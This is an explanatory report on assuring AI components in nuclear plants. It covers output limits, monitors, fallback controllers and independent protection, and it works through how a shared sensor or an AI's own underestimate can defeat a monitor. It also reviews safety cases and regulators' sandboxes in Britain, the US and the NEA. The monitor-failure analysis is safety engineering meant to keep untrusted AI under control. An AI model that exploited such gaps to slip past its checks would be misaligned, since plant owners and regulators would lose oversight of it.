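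The statement is more defensible for functions that act in rare accidents. In the feedwater example, the network's pfd had to be below about 0.021 to keep the plant in the NRC's lowest risk band. Completing 142 demands without a failure would support that limit at 95 per cent confidence, and a simulator could run them in an afternoon. But the owner would also have to show that no more than about 2 per cent of real feedwater losses differ from the simulated ones in ways that defeat the network, and none of these methods can establish that from simulated tests.

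## Limits, monitors and independent protection around an AI component

If nobody can show how rarely a neural network will fail in an accident, a plant may still be able to use it by resting the safety claim on simpler equipment around it. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest that if conventional systems limit what goes into and comes out of an AI component, people may be able to trust the wider architecture instead of the component itself. (The architecture is the way the parts are arranged and connected.)

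One example is the learned feedwater controller from earlier sections, which moves a valve to keep the water level in a steam generator near 50 per cent. If the level falls too low, the steam generator stops carrying heat away from the core. If the level rises too high, water can get into the steam pipes and damage the turbine.

### What each part does

Engineers can put five kinds of protection around the controller. These include guards, such as output limits, which restrict what the AI can do, and monitors, which check its behaviour and trigger a safe response.

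| Part | What it senses | What it decides | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit | The AI's command, and perhaps reactor power | Whether the command is within a fixed range and rate of change | Passes the command on or substitutes the nearest permitted one |
| Monitor | Water level, flow and the AI's commands | Whether the plant is leaving its normal range | Raises an alarm or switches to the fallback controller |
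| Fallback controller | Water level and flow | Where the valve should be, by a conventional rule | Runs the valve until staff restore the AI |
| Isolation | Nothing | Nothing, because the design fixes it | Keeps the AI's data and electrical faults out of other systems |
| Protection system | Level and pressure, from its own sensors | Whether a reading has passed a trip limit | Trips the reactor and starts emergency feedwater |

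The surest way to limit an AI component's output is to remove the dangerous action altogether. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a learned controller for the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. The controller's developers removed use of the auxiliary coils from its available actions and retrained it. It then controlled the plasma without straining the machine.

Penalising a dangerous action during training is a weaker measure. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025), a simulated chemical reactor had to stay below 480 K, and training added a penalty of 100,000 whenever the temperature went higher. With one learning method, the reactor still exceeded the limit in both trials.

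A monitor has to act while the fallback controller can still recover. Suppose the output limits prevent the level from falling faster than one percentage point a second. The monitor takes 3 seconds to detect a problem, and the fallback needs another 12 to stop the fall, so the level can drop 15 points. If the protection system trips the reactor at 20 per cent, the monitor must start to act at 35 per cent or above. A stricter rate limit that halved the fastest fall would lower that threshold to 27.5 per cent, so the AI could operate over a wider range of levels.

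A one-way data link often provides the isolation, letting the controller receive plant readings but not send anything to the protection system. The protection system works the same way whether a network, a conventional controller or a person caused the low level, so its designers don't have to predict how the network might fail.

Nuclear plants already have something like this arrangement. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby point to the plants' control, limitation and shutdown systems. The control system makes routine adjustments, the limitation system corrects larger deviations, and the shutdown system acts if both have failed.

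### The cost of a shared sensor

Suppose the learned controller issues ten hazardous commands a year. The monitor catches 99 per cent of them, and an independent protection system has a pfd of 0.001. The number that get past both is:

10 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0001 per year

That is one unprotected event in 10,000 years. By the rule in the previous section, showing the same figure for the controller alone would take about 30,000 years of failure-free running. The monitor needs only 299 failure-free tests and the protection system 2,995, provided the tests resemble the hazardous events that will occur.

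Now suppose the monitor and the protection system both use the same level transmitter. In 5 per cent of the cases the monitor misses, it does so because that transmitter reads wrongly, which defeats the protection system too. The frequency becomes:

10 × 0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.005 per year

That is one event in about 200 years, or fifty times as many. Most of the obvious improvements hardly help:

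| Arrangement | Unprotected events per year |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0.0001 |
| 5% of missed cases defeat both | 0.0051 |
| The same, with a protection system ten times better | 0.0050 |
| The same, with a monitor that catches 99.9% but still misses every shared-sensor case | 0.0050 |
| Shared cases reduced to 0.5% by separating sensors | 0.0006 |

The monitor misses only one command in ten years, and the shared fault causes one in twenty of those misses, so operating experience would not reveal the problem in time. Engineers could find the shared transmitter on a wiring diagram in an afternoon.

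Other links are harder to find, such as two designers misunderstanding the same accident. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can validate the independence of two diverse systems. To show directly that the monitor and the protection system fail together no more than once in 100,000 hazardous commands, testers would need about 300,000 trials of the pair without a joint failure, the same number as for a single system. The NRC's diversity policy avoids this difficulty by assuming that a shared digital failure has happened.

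### A maintenance tool that trips the reactor

AI can also make the protection system act more often, even when the AI controls nothing. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends which tasks to reduce. The turbine is not a safety system, but if reduced maintenance causes more spurious turbine trips, the reactor trips after them, and the protection system has to act each time.

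Suppose, for illustration, that reactor trips caused by the turbine rise from 0.4 to 1.2 a year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor trips caused by the turbine, per year | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Reactor trips from other causes, per year | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total demands on the protection system, per year | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Failures to trip on demand, per year, at a pfd of 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |

The protection system is as reliable on each trip as before, but with 80 per cent more trips a year, it fails 80 per cent more often. If the chance of core damage in the plant's PRA is one in a million per trip, the extra 0.8 trips a year add 8 × 10⁻⁷ per year to the core damage frequency. That is within the NRC's lowest band for licence changes, but above the 5 × 10⁻⁷ that the agency has proposed as the limit for changes owners may approve themselves.

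The owner might take years to notice. Three or more turbine-related trips in two years would be unusual at the old rate, with a probability of about 5 per cent, but the probability at the new rate is only 43 per cent. After two years, the record will more likely than not look normal.

None of the five parts in the first table prevents this. Isolating the tool's computer from the protection system would not help, because the effect travels through worn turbine parts. Adelard therefore wants owners who claim that an AI does not interfere with safety functions to also show that its failures do not put undue stress on the safety system. Here the owner could limit how far the tool may extend any maintenance interval, and could monitor early signs of wear, such as vibration, instead of counting trips.

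### Where guards stop working

A monitor needs a safe state to switch the system to. For many factory machines that state is "off", but a tripped reactor still has to get rid of its decay heat. The feedwater valve has no safe position, since closing it cuts off water to the steam generator and leaving it fully open eventually overfills the generator. The fallback must therefore keep controlling the valve, so it needs its own sensors, power and assurance.

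Strict monitors also cause false interventions. If the learned controller issues one command a second, it issues about 31.5 million a year, of which ten are hazardous in this example. A monitor that wrongly rejected one harmless command in a million would make about 32 false interventions a year, compared with about ten justified ones. If each false intervention tripped the reactor, the extra trips would add about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year to the core damage frequency at the rate assumed above. The NRC would not normally consider a change that added a third of that. Switching to a fallback controller unnecessarily does far less harm than tripping the reactor, which is one reason to have a step between ordinary control and shutdown.

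Output limits can also be too tight. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) notes that in several studies learned controllers followed changes in reactor conditions better than a conventional controller with fixed settings. It also argues that sensor readings and safety margins must be hard constraints on what a model may decide. If those constraints are narrow, they can remove the learned controller's advantage. For example, if the limits keep its valve within 2 per cent of the position a conventional controller would choose, it will behave much like the conventional controller, and the plant will gain little for the extra expense.

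Plausible but wrong outputs are harder to catch, because a guard can reject an output only if it can recognise that the output is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that any system that acts on the world needs a model of it. In a self-driving car, machine learning builds that model from camera images, and they maintain that nobody can assure its accuracy. A guard that relied on the same model would share its errors. Nuclear plants are better off because a transmitter measures water level directly, and a conventional guard can use the reading.

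The emergency adviser is harder to check. A conventional guard could confirm that the recommended procedure exists and that the plant's readings meet the conditions for starting it, which would stop an invented procedure. But if two real procedures both fit the readings, the guard could not choose between them, because that takes the judgement the plant bought the adviser to provide.

A calculation can sometimes protect against an AI component's errors. *GURU* (2026) is a design for automating engineering work that includes a digital twin of a small transportable reactor. It uses learned models to rank the options and validated physics models to confirm and decide. This works only where the physics models cover the situation and run fast enough.

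### Minimise trust in the AI, or assure the AI itself

Bloomfield (City St George's, University of London) and Rushby (SRI International) call the strategy described so far the dependability perspective. It aims to minimise the trust placed in the AI, whereas the "trustworthy AI" perspective tries to provide assurance for the AI itself. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), they describe the choice as one between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI", and urge engineers to stop pursuing "safe AI".

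Bloomfield and Rushby start from the standard that engineers apply to other critical components. Testing is not enough, and engineers must also know how the component works, how it fails and why it has the properties they need. Nobody knows this about a large neural network. Further training can suppress some bad behaviour, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect the result to be imperfect because there are very many defects and each is rare. They conclude that the AI should be treated as an untrusted black box, with something outside it to check its outputs.

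There is also a practical advantage. The evidence for a hard output limit or a separate protection system remains valid when developers retrain the network, whereas evidence about the network itself mostly does not. (The monitor's 99 per cent is an exception, because a new version may produce hazardous commands of a kind the monitor catches less often.)

External protection can make an AI component harmless without making it useful. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance as grounds for confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes and will not introduce unacceptable risks. External protection supports only the second requirement. For the emergency adviser, the two requirements are nearly the same, because failing to identify the accident is itself dangerous.

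The number of unprotected events also depends on how the AI behaves. If ageing sensors raise the number of hazardous commands from ten a year to 100, unprotected events also rise tenfold, even if every guard works as before. Somebody therefore has to measure the AI's performance. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) proposes choosing measurable properties, such as a sensor's accuracy, and stating the uncertainty in each measurement. Where a guard cannot perceive without machine learning, assuring a learned component is unavoidable.

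Bloomfield and Rushby concede this last point. They accept that both perspectives are needed, that real systems lie on a continuum between them, and that a guard may use AI if it is diverse from the AI it checks. CNSC, ONR and NRC also take a middle position. They expect an AI component's integrity to come largely from the architecture, but say that owners who rely on other components must still understand how the AI can fail. Adelard's advice to ONR broadly agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby, but this is not independent support, because Bloomfield also works for Adelard.

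For control and protection, the dependability side has the better argument, because conventional sensors can measure most of what a guard needs. A guard also makes the AI much easier to assure. The owner of the feedwater controller has to show that it issues no more than about ten hazardous commands a year, instead of one in 10,000 years, and a few months of trials could show that. If an AI adviser is poor, the plant has much less to fall back on.

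### A verified wrapper for an inspection robot

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, designed a guard of this kind for a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear storage facility. The robot visits four points in a fixed order. A "safety wrapper" sits between the navigation software and the software that drives the motors, and it has three modes:

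- In Patrol mode, the robot moves at full speed and accepts commands.
- In Caution mode, which starts when radiation passes a first threshold, it continues its route slowly.
- In Emergency Retrieval mode, which starts at a second threshold, it stops and waits for someone to recover it.

In the second and third modes, the wrapper ignores commands from both the operator and the navigation software, so it protects against errors by either one.

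The team modelled the wrapper and used a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. It found 209 states and proved that the wrapper always responds in the same way to the same sequence of events and never reaches a state from which it cannot continue. Designers want the guard to be simple because a model with so few states can be checked completely, which nobody could do for a large neural network.

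The proof applies only to the wrapper's logic. In the design, the navigation controller reads the radiation sensor, classifies the level as green, amber or red, and passes the result to the wrapper. If the controller reports green in a high-radiation area, the wrapper will follow its proven logic and keep the robot at full speed. This is the same shared-sensor problem, and a separate radiation detector wired to the wrapper would largely solve it.

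The team's second, probabilistic model assumes a 1 per cent chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move. Over four moves that comes to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 per cent, if nothing stops the robot earlier. The wrapper can slow the robot, but in the model this does not reduce the chance of entry. The safe state is also questionable, because the robot stops where the radiation is highest and a person may have to fetch it.

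Abeywickrama and colleagues present the robot as an illustrative scenario and leave learned components to future work. They have shown that engineers can prove properties of a wrapper, but they have not yet shown how well a wrapper contains a learned controller.

### Advice for a simulated sodium-cooled reactor

Researchers at North Carolina State University and other institutions went further towards autonomous reactor control, though only in simulation. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) describes their system, which they connected to a simulator of Experimental Breeder Reactor II. Two pumps push liquid sodium through the reactor's core, and in the test accident one of them slows to half speed over 50 seconds.

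The system first uses a small neural network to estimate the peak fuel temperature, which the study assumes no sensor can measure, from three sodium temperatures. It then lists possible speeds for the second pump, and another network predicts the highest fuel temperature each would produce. It recommends the option with the largest margin below 685 °C, or a reactor trip if no option is safe. The networks were trained on 1,024 simulated runs of the accident with different responses.

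Ten seconds into the accident, the system recommended running the second pump at 150 per cent of normal speed.

| | Peak fuel temperature |
|---|---|
| No action | 698.8 °C |
| Safety limit | 685 °C |
| The system's prediction if operators follow its advice | 664.1 °C |
| Simulated result of following its advice | 655.5 °C |

The conditions were favourable because the sensors were exact and the researchers paused the simulator while the system calculated. When they made the pump slow down faster than in any training run, the system classified a significant share of unsafe outcomes as safe. When the pump slowed down more gradually, the system made fewer mistakes, and they erred toward caution.

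Lin and colleagues added a monitor for such cases, called a discrepancy checker. After the plant has acted on a recommendation, the checker compares the current fuel temperature with the predicted one and calls for a trip if the two differ too much. The researchers left the checker out of the tests with faster and slower pumps, so those tests do not show how many of the errors it would catch.

The checker also relies on the network that made the original diagnosis, both for the current temperature and for the starting point of the prediction. If the network's estimate is too low, both temperatures in the comparison may be too low and still match. The network's largest error in the successful test was 13 °C. If it underestimated by that much, fuel at 697 °C would appear to be at 684 °C, just under the limit. A conventional trip on low pump speed or sodium flow would not depend on the network.

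More recent projects have applied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to other reactor types. For example, *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) uses it to supervise a digital twin of a salt-cooled reactor.

### The operator as monitor

Lin and colleagues designed their system mainly to advise an operator, who therefore also monitors it. In the test accident, the advice came ten seconds after the pump began to slow, and the fuel reached its highest temperature at about 53 seconds. The operator would have had at most 43 seconds to read the recommendation, decide whether to believe it and speed up the second pump. Under the British principle mentioned earlier, a plant should not depend on human action within 30 minutes of a fast-acting fault.

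Real events can move just as fast. After the mishandled switch to manual control at Arkansas Nuclear One, reactor power rose excessively within about 40 seconds.

Operators may check an AI system's output poorly even when they have enough time. CNSC, ONR and NRC explain that operators have good reason to trust their instruments, because the instruments are reliable, operators can memorise the logic behind them, and they can usually detect a faulty instrument by comparing it with a second one. These reasons mostly do not apply to an AI system. Operators may distrust it and second-guess correct advice, or they may come to assume that it is always right and stop checking.

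An attentive operator may still have nothing to check the AI's output against. In the test by Lin and colleagues, for example, the operator would have had no direct reading of the fuel temperature to compare with the system's estimate. Adelard warns that some AI failures will be opaque to operators or look like correct output, so a plant cannot assume that operators will intervene.

An operator who caught half of the hazardous commands would be a poor substitute for the automatic monitor in the earlier calculation. With ten hazardous commands a year and a fully independent protection system, the rate of unprotected events would be 10 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.005 per year, as high as with the shared sensor.

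CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest displays that show how uncertain the AI is, alarms for questionable performance, and training in how to recognise its failures and take control from it. Where there is time, plants could also have staff record their own judgement before they see the AI's. A maintenance engineer with a week to decide on a pump overhaul can easily do that, and the plant could then keep a running count of how often the two disagree.

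## Safety cases and regulators' trial reviews

A safety case combines evidence about an AI system into a structured argument that a regulator can examine. For an AI that advises a plant's engineers, the evidence can include test results, limits on its outputs, a separate protection system and a count of how often the engineers disagree with it. None of these is enough on its own to show that the AI is safe to use. British, American and international groups have practised such examinations for AI, using mock safety cases and a mock licence application.

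### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that the owner wants the regulator to accept, such as "this detector is safe to use for planning pump overhauls". Evidence is a test result, an analysis or a record that others can check. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, often by breaking the claim into smaller ones that are easier to support.

For a British trial in 2023, Adelard wrote a safety case outline that would suit most AI components. According to ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, the top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Three smaller claims support it: a system that met the requirements would be safe, the system meets them now, and it will continue to meet them. The table applies this outline to the bearing detector from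 earlier sections, using invented evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| It is enough to find 90 per cent of failing bearings two weeks ahead | Technicians need ten days to change a bearing | A bearing that loses its oil can fail within hours |
| The detector does this now | It recognised all 29 failing bearings in a test | The 29 recordings came from only ten pumps |
| It will go on doing this | Technicians compare it with a handheld instrument every month | Nobody repeats the comparison after replacing a sensor |

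A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it. The loss of oil contradicts the first claim. The use of only ten pumps doesn't cast doubt on the evidence for the second claim, but it weakens the support that evidence gives the claim. If the recordings count as only ten independent tests, they support a detection rate of 74 per cent, instead of 90, at 95 per cent confidence.

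The owner can answer a defeater with more evidence (recordings from 19 other pumps), a weaker claim (74 per cent) or a change to the plant (an oil-pressure alarm that does not use the network). If none of these removes the defeater, the owner should record it as remaining doubt, because even a small doubt can account for most of the expected failure probability.

A safety case can give false comfort if its writers do not look hard for defeaters. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because its writers assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe.

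### The British two-part test

ONR expects two kinds of evidence for a safety system that depends on software. The first, production excellence, is evidence that the supplier followed accepted standards and controlled every stage of development and verification. The second, independent confidence-building measures, comes from checks by people who did not develop the software. These checks cover both the test programme and the final software on the hardware that will run it (Anderson and Dennis, 2023, *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*). They can include statistical testing and static analysis, which examines code without running it.

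The two parts compensate for each other's weaknesses. A careful supplier can still leave a fault in the program, and a carelessly written program can still pass a test by luck, but a serious fault is less likely to get past both a good process and independent checkers.

Both parts are harder to apply to a trained network, because neither process reviews nor static analysis can show that the network recognises a failing bearing. Independent testers can still run a statistical test, but they need their own recordings. If they use the supplier's, any mistakes in the labels will carry over into the test.

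Suppliers may also be reluctant to help. ONR warned in April 2026 that intellectual property could become an issue when plants ask outside vendors for evidence about their AI components or training data. Participants in the 2023 trial also expected difficulty getting access to code. They suggested that many hours of industrial operation could count towards production excellence when the reliability claim is low. But the same report advises owners to assume that old training data are inadequate when an AI system moves to a new operation. Experience from a car factory is weak evidence for a nuclear site for the same reason.

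ONR's 2021 study found that the British safety principles are strong but that the guidance beneath them needs to be interpreted for AI. Adelard's 2026 route map proposes that ONR consider replacing the two-part test with more detailed claims, arguments and evidence, and with assurance based on properties. For the bearing detector, the owner might make separate claims about its detection rate on each make of pump, its false alarms, its response to a dead sensor and the time it takes to raise an alarm.

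This would make gaps easier to find. A supplier could not use an excellent process to make up for having no winter recordings. However, the present test guarantees that two groups produce evidence, and twenty good claims that all depend on one supplier's data set would be weaker than they looked. Adelard's proposal is only a line in a research programme and does not settle this, but ONR could keep the benefit of the present test by requiring independent evidence for the properties that matter most.

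### How ALARP lets benefits count

The duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) applies to the whole activity, so an AI component that sometimes fails can be justified if it removes more risk than it adds.

The standard example is a glove box, a sealed container in which technicians handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. In the 2023 trial's proposal, robot arms would replace this labour-intensive work. A person might drive the arms while the AI applied force through the controls to prevent collisions, or the AI might run the whole task under remote supervision. The main hazards were a leak and injury to the operator.

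Suppose that four technicians each receive 5 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) a year, or 20 mSv in total, and that the robot removes all of it. Suppose also that a bad robot movement can puncture the box, exposing the clean-up crew to 100 mSv between them. The robot reduces the total dose as long as it punctures the box less than 20/100 = 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. This is a far easier target than those for a protection system. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the robot meets it would take about 15 robot-years without a puncture, or three years with five test robots.

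The result depends heavily on the alternative. If people could drive the arms from another room without AI, they might avoid 18 of the 20 mSv and never puncture the box. The AI would then avoid only the remaining 2 mSv, so it could puncture the box no more than once in 50 years, and the owner would need 150 robot-years of evidence. Adelard similarly expects owners to have trouble justifying AI under ALARP where a conventional system can do the job adequately. It also warns that success is unlikely if recovering from the AI's failures is far more hazardous than the task it automates.

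Adding up doses can also hide who receives them. Four technicians who each receive 5 mSv a year are in a different position from one cleaner who receives 50 mSv in a day, and legal dose limits apply to each person whatever the total. Participants in the trial preferred to rely less on the calculation. The key change they identified was a container strong enough to withstand the greatest force the arms could exert in a fault, so that a bad movement could not cause a leak.

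#### Benefits are easy to assert

Critics can object that owners will find it easier to claim a benefit than to establish a failure rate. ONR's second trial, which finished in March 2026 and covered AI for inspecting welds and for handling nuclear waste, supports this objection.

| Use | Estimated saving | Evidence on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Checking weld radiographs | About £20 million on a typical new plant | A target of 90 per cent detection |
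| Judging how runny waste sludge is | £100 million to £500 million | A preliminary target; no training data yet |
| Sorting waste | More than £400 million across the decommissioning estate | About 80 per cent detection |

These savings are mostly financial, and saving money does not by itself make anyone safer. A reduction in radiation dose is much harder to exaggerate, because technicians wear dosimeters and the plant already has the records. The objection is most serious for benefits far in the future. ONR wants submissions for innovative systems to include their strategic benefits, and Anderson and Dennis allow an owner to defend a prototype that is not the best choice for today's task by citing its long-term benefits, an argument that could justify almost any prototype.

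A fair comparison would estimate the failure rate and the benefit with the same caution. If an owner must use the upper confidence limit for the failure rate, it should use the lower confidence limit for the benefit.

### Gaps in the American guidance

In June 2023, the NRC began assessing whether its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply, could accommodate AI. For each guide, the Southwest Research Institute asked whether its scope included possible uses of AI, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow them, and whether it gave reviewers enough guidance to evaluate them. The report, published in October 2024, found potential gaps in 71 guides. The gaps fall into eight categories, which Nuclear Engineering International explains.

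| Category | The potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The wording assumes that a person does the task |
| Special computations | Reviewers have too little guidance on calculations made with AI |
| Testing before and during start-up | Test programmes may omit AI systems |
| Habitability | Rules on air and radiation in control rooms assume that people work there |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The wording assumes that people carry out the checks (the largest category) |
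| Safety-related software | The guides are adequate but may need additions for AI |
| Radiation safety support | Only certified professionals may do certain tasks |
| Training and human factors | Operators' jobs may change |

Most of these categories concern work that the guides assume a person will do, and new wording could fix many of them. Special computations, start-up testing and software are harder because the NRC needs to know what counts as good evidence. The regulations themselves rarely conflict with AI. Two exceptions are the requirements that models of emergency core cooling and of how easily metal fractures be based on physics.

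In summarizing the finding, the NRC describes the framework as "generally sufficient to accommodate" AI. That is reasonable as a judgment of whether the rules permit AI, but less reassuring about whether a reviewer could judge an application. In September 2025, Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, told an NRC workshop that without guidance, both applicants and evaluators find it difficult to tell whether a submission is complete.

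Dennis (2025) presents the conclusions of the AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group, which considered nine ways forward. The group sorted them into two categories but did not rank the options within each.

| Preferred | Less desirable |
|---|---|
| A technical report in the NRC's NUREG series | Revise the existing guides one by one |
| A research information letter | Rely on consensus standards for AI |
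| Interim staff guidance | Change nothing |
| A desk guide for NRC staff | Start a new rulemaking |
| One regulatory guide for all uses of AI | |

The group recommended that each part of the agency choose the document that suits its work, starting with topics where AI is closest to use, such as online monitoring. None of the preferred documents would bind an applicant as a regulation does, so the NRC could revise them quickly as the technology changed, but an applicant who followed one would be less certain of approval.

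Progress since then has been slow. Dennis expected a research information letter based on a trial review of a monitoring system, and the review team expected to publish its report in early 2026. On 12 March, the NRC held a symposium session on a draft of the report. It scheduled its seventh AI workshop for 15 September to cover regulatory considerations and research, but most slots on the agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* were still open in mid-August. The agency's overview of its AI work, last reviewed on 5 November, mentions neither the letter nor a final report, so both were probably still unpublished.

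### The sodium monitor

That trial review is the closest of the rehearsals to an American licence application. According to Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, companies at the NRC workshop asked the agency for regulatory sandboxes, in which they and the regulator could work through an AI application together. The trial offered something similar on a small scale. Argonne National Laboratory played the applicant, Sandia National Laboratories designed the evaluation, and NRC staff took part.

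The equipment was a real sodium loop, Argonne's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop. It holds 750 gallons of liquid sodium at up to 650 °C and has more than 1,000 sensors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Argonne* (2026). Operators of sodium-cooled reactors must keep the coolant clean. The loop does this partly with a cold trap, which cools the sodium until impurities solidify and stay in the trap.

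The AI monitors this purification system for faults. In *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025), engineers first calibrate a physics model on data from the loop. A gap between the model's predictions and the sensor readings is a symptom of a fault. The AI then combines the symptoms with estimates of how common each fault is (prior probabilities) and ranks the possible explanations.

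An invented example shows how much the priors matter. Suppose the measured sodium flow is lower than the model predicts.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of this reading | Result | Result if the prior for a blocked trap is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold trap partly blocked | 1% | 90% | 25% | 62% |
| Flow sensor drifting | 3% | 60% | 49% | 25% |
| No fault | 96% | 1% | 26% | 13% |

To get each result, the program multiplies the prior by the chance of the reading and divides by the total for all three explanations. With the first set of priors, a technician would start with the sensor. With the second, the technician would start with the trap, although the readings are identical. (The prior for "no fault" falls to 92 per cent in the last column.)

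Argonne wrote a mock safety analysis report, and the Sandia team evaluated it in two steps. The first step rates a report on five criteria, each with four levels, to determine whether it is ready for review.

| Criterion | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | High confidence, with tests on the end use and strong uncertainty estimates |
| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Continuous testing |
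| Transparency | Black box | Users have an accurate mental model |
| Safety and security | Unknown | High confidence in the system's integrity |
| Usability | None | Intuitive, and adapts to the user and task |

The second step examines the same five subjects in depth and ends with requests for additional information, as a real NRC review does. Vilim and colleagues list 12 typical questions. Three are about method, such as how the applicant split the data between training and testing. Two are about behaviour, including what happens when someone removes a faulty sensor. The other seven are about use in the plant: how the applicant set the detection threshold and the prior probabilities, when staff should recalibrate the model, what performance is good enough for deployment, and how the monitor fits into maintenance procedures.

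The team concluded that applicants should think about deployment while they are still developing the AI, and that reviewers should pay close attention to deployment. It also proposed using the first step as a readiness checklist that applicants could see in advance. For future work, it recommended deriving the required accuracy from its effect on the safety of the whole system. Without that link, nobody could say whether a reported accuracy of, for example, 95 per cent was enough.

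The monitor was easy to review by the standards of AI, because its core is a physics model and a reviewer can trace how it gets from symptom to diagnosis. A deep neural network doing the same job would raise most of the same questions about deployment and many more about the model itself.

### RegLab and the limits of explanation

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, runs RegLab, an international version of the sandbox. RegLab grew out of the 2023 British trial and an international pilot, and will run from March 2025 to September 2027 (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025, *International Regulatory Sandbox*). Its supporters include the regulators of Canada, France, Japan, Spain, Britain and the United States.

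For the first cycle, participants invented a typical AI system that looks for anomalies in a plant's live operating data. They wrote a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards (the controls that stop nuclear material from being diverted to weapons) and environmental protection, and examined it over two workshops. NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* reports that about 30 regulators, plant owners, vendors and technologists attended the Toronto workshop in October 2025.

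They found the data and the explanations hardest to justify. For the data, they wanted independent verification, records an auditor could trace, and tight boundaries to keep the AI from working outside the conditions it was trained on. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says that AI systems must be able to "show their working" in a form that others can measure and audit, but that explainability alone is not enough where the safety implications are high.

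Nuclear News describes a case in which participants considered using the AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. For example, if the limit for a temperature is 330 °C, the plant might normally stay below 320 °C because operators may be slow to notice a problem. An AI that notices problems sooner could justify raising that to 325 °C. If the AI missed a problem, a clear explanation of its reasoning would help investigators, but the plant would still have only half its usual margin. The participants therefore insisted on diverse and redundant barriers, such as a physics model or fixed rules to confirm the AI's output.

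They also asked whether a regulator might acquire some legal responsibility for what plant data show if the AI gives it live access to them, a question technical assessors might overlook. The report identified missing standards and recommended working groups to write guidance on verification, the practical boundaries of AI applications and the management of remaining risks.

### Two British sandboxes

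The organisers of the 2023 British trial describe it as the world's first regulatory sandbox in the nuclear industry. ONR and the Environment Agency completed it in eight months. Plant owners, regulators and researchers challenged a mock case for each of two applications, first as a whole and then in a workshop on its four hardest topics.

The glove box was one application. The group thought the AI's reliability could not be quantified, and feared that reliability figures could encourage the wrong behaviour. The report advises users to assume, until better methods exist, that the AI's probability of failure is 1 wherever a failure could have significant consequences. The NRC's test for shared digital failures uses the same assumption. The group also recommended freezing the AI's algorithms, since a system that kept learning might conflict with licence conditions on plant modifications and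 operating instructions.

#### Structural integrity

The other application used AI to help decide which parts of a plant to inspect for cracks and other defects. Human inspectors find about 90 per cent of defects. As an adviser, the AI would recommend additional places to inspect, so a mistake would mostly waste time. As a supervisor, it could also decide that a part needed no inspection, so a mistake could leave a crack undetected.

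In a separate workshop, participants agreed that the use of machine learning should depend on how much the component matters.

| Safety significance of the component | Use of machine learning |
|---|---|
| Low | Inform automated processes and try out ideas where failure does little harm |
| Higher | Optimise safety margins, if engineers treat the uncertainty conservatively |
| Highest | Provide insight into component data and existing margins |

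For components at the highest level, ONR considered it difficult to use machine learning as a primary argument in a safety case. A reactor pressure vessel would be one such component, since no backup would be adequate if it burst. An AI analysis might lead engineers to re-examine a weld, but the claim that the vessel will not burst would still depend on conventional evidence.

This grading by consequence is stricter than a general instruction to do more work on important items, because the AI's permitted role shrinks as the stakes rise. The middle row is the least settled, because the same trial found that it may be impossible to determine the precise uncertainty of an AI output. Engineers would then have to add a margin for an uncertainty they could not measure, and a large enough margin would cancel out the margin the AI had saved.

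#### Welds and waste

According to ONR (2026), the second sandbox brought in more than 20 people from ten organisations and used more detailed examples from companies. In the weld application, one network sorts radiographs into "cleared" and "with defects", and another identifies which defects need action. A radiographer reviews the films with actionable defects but only a sample of the rest.

The target is the current industry standard, which is to detect 90 per cent of actionable defects with 95 per cent confidence. Testers could show that a network meets it with 29 defects and no misses, or 46 defects and one miss. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 films show an actionable defect. A network that just met the target would clear ten of them, and a radiographer who rechecked one in twenty cleared films would probably see none of the ten. A human who found 90 per cent would also miss ten, but the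 network's misses may all be the same kind of flaw in the same kind of joint, which could leave several bad welds in one part of the plant.

The test data also lack images of sound welds. The developers train and test their models only on images of defects, so the tests can measure how many defects the networks find but not how many false alarms they raise. If the networks wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the 9,900 sound films, the radiographer would have 495 false alarms to check along with the 90 real defects.

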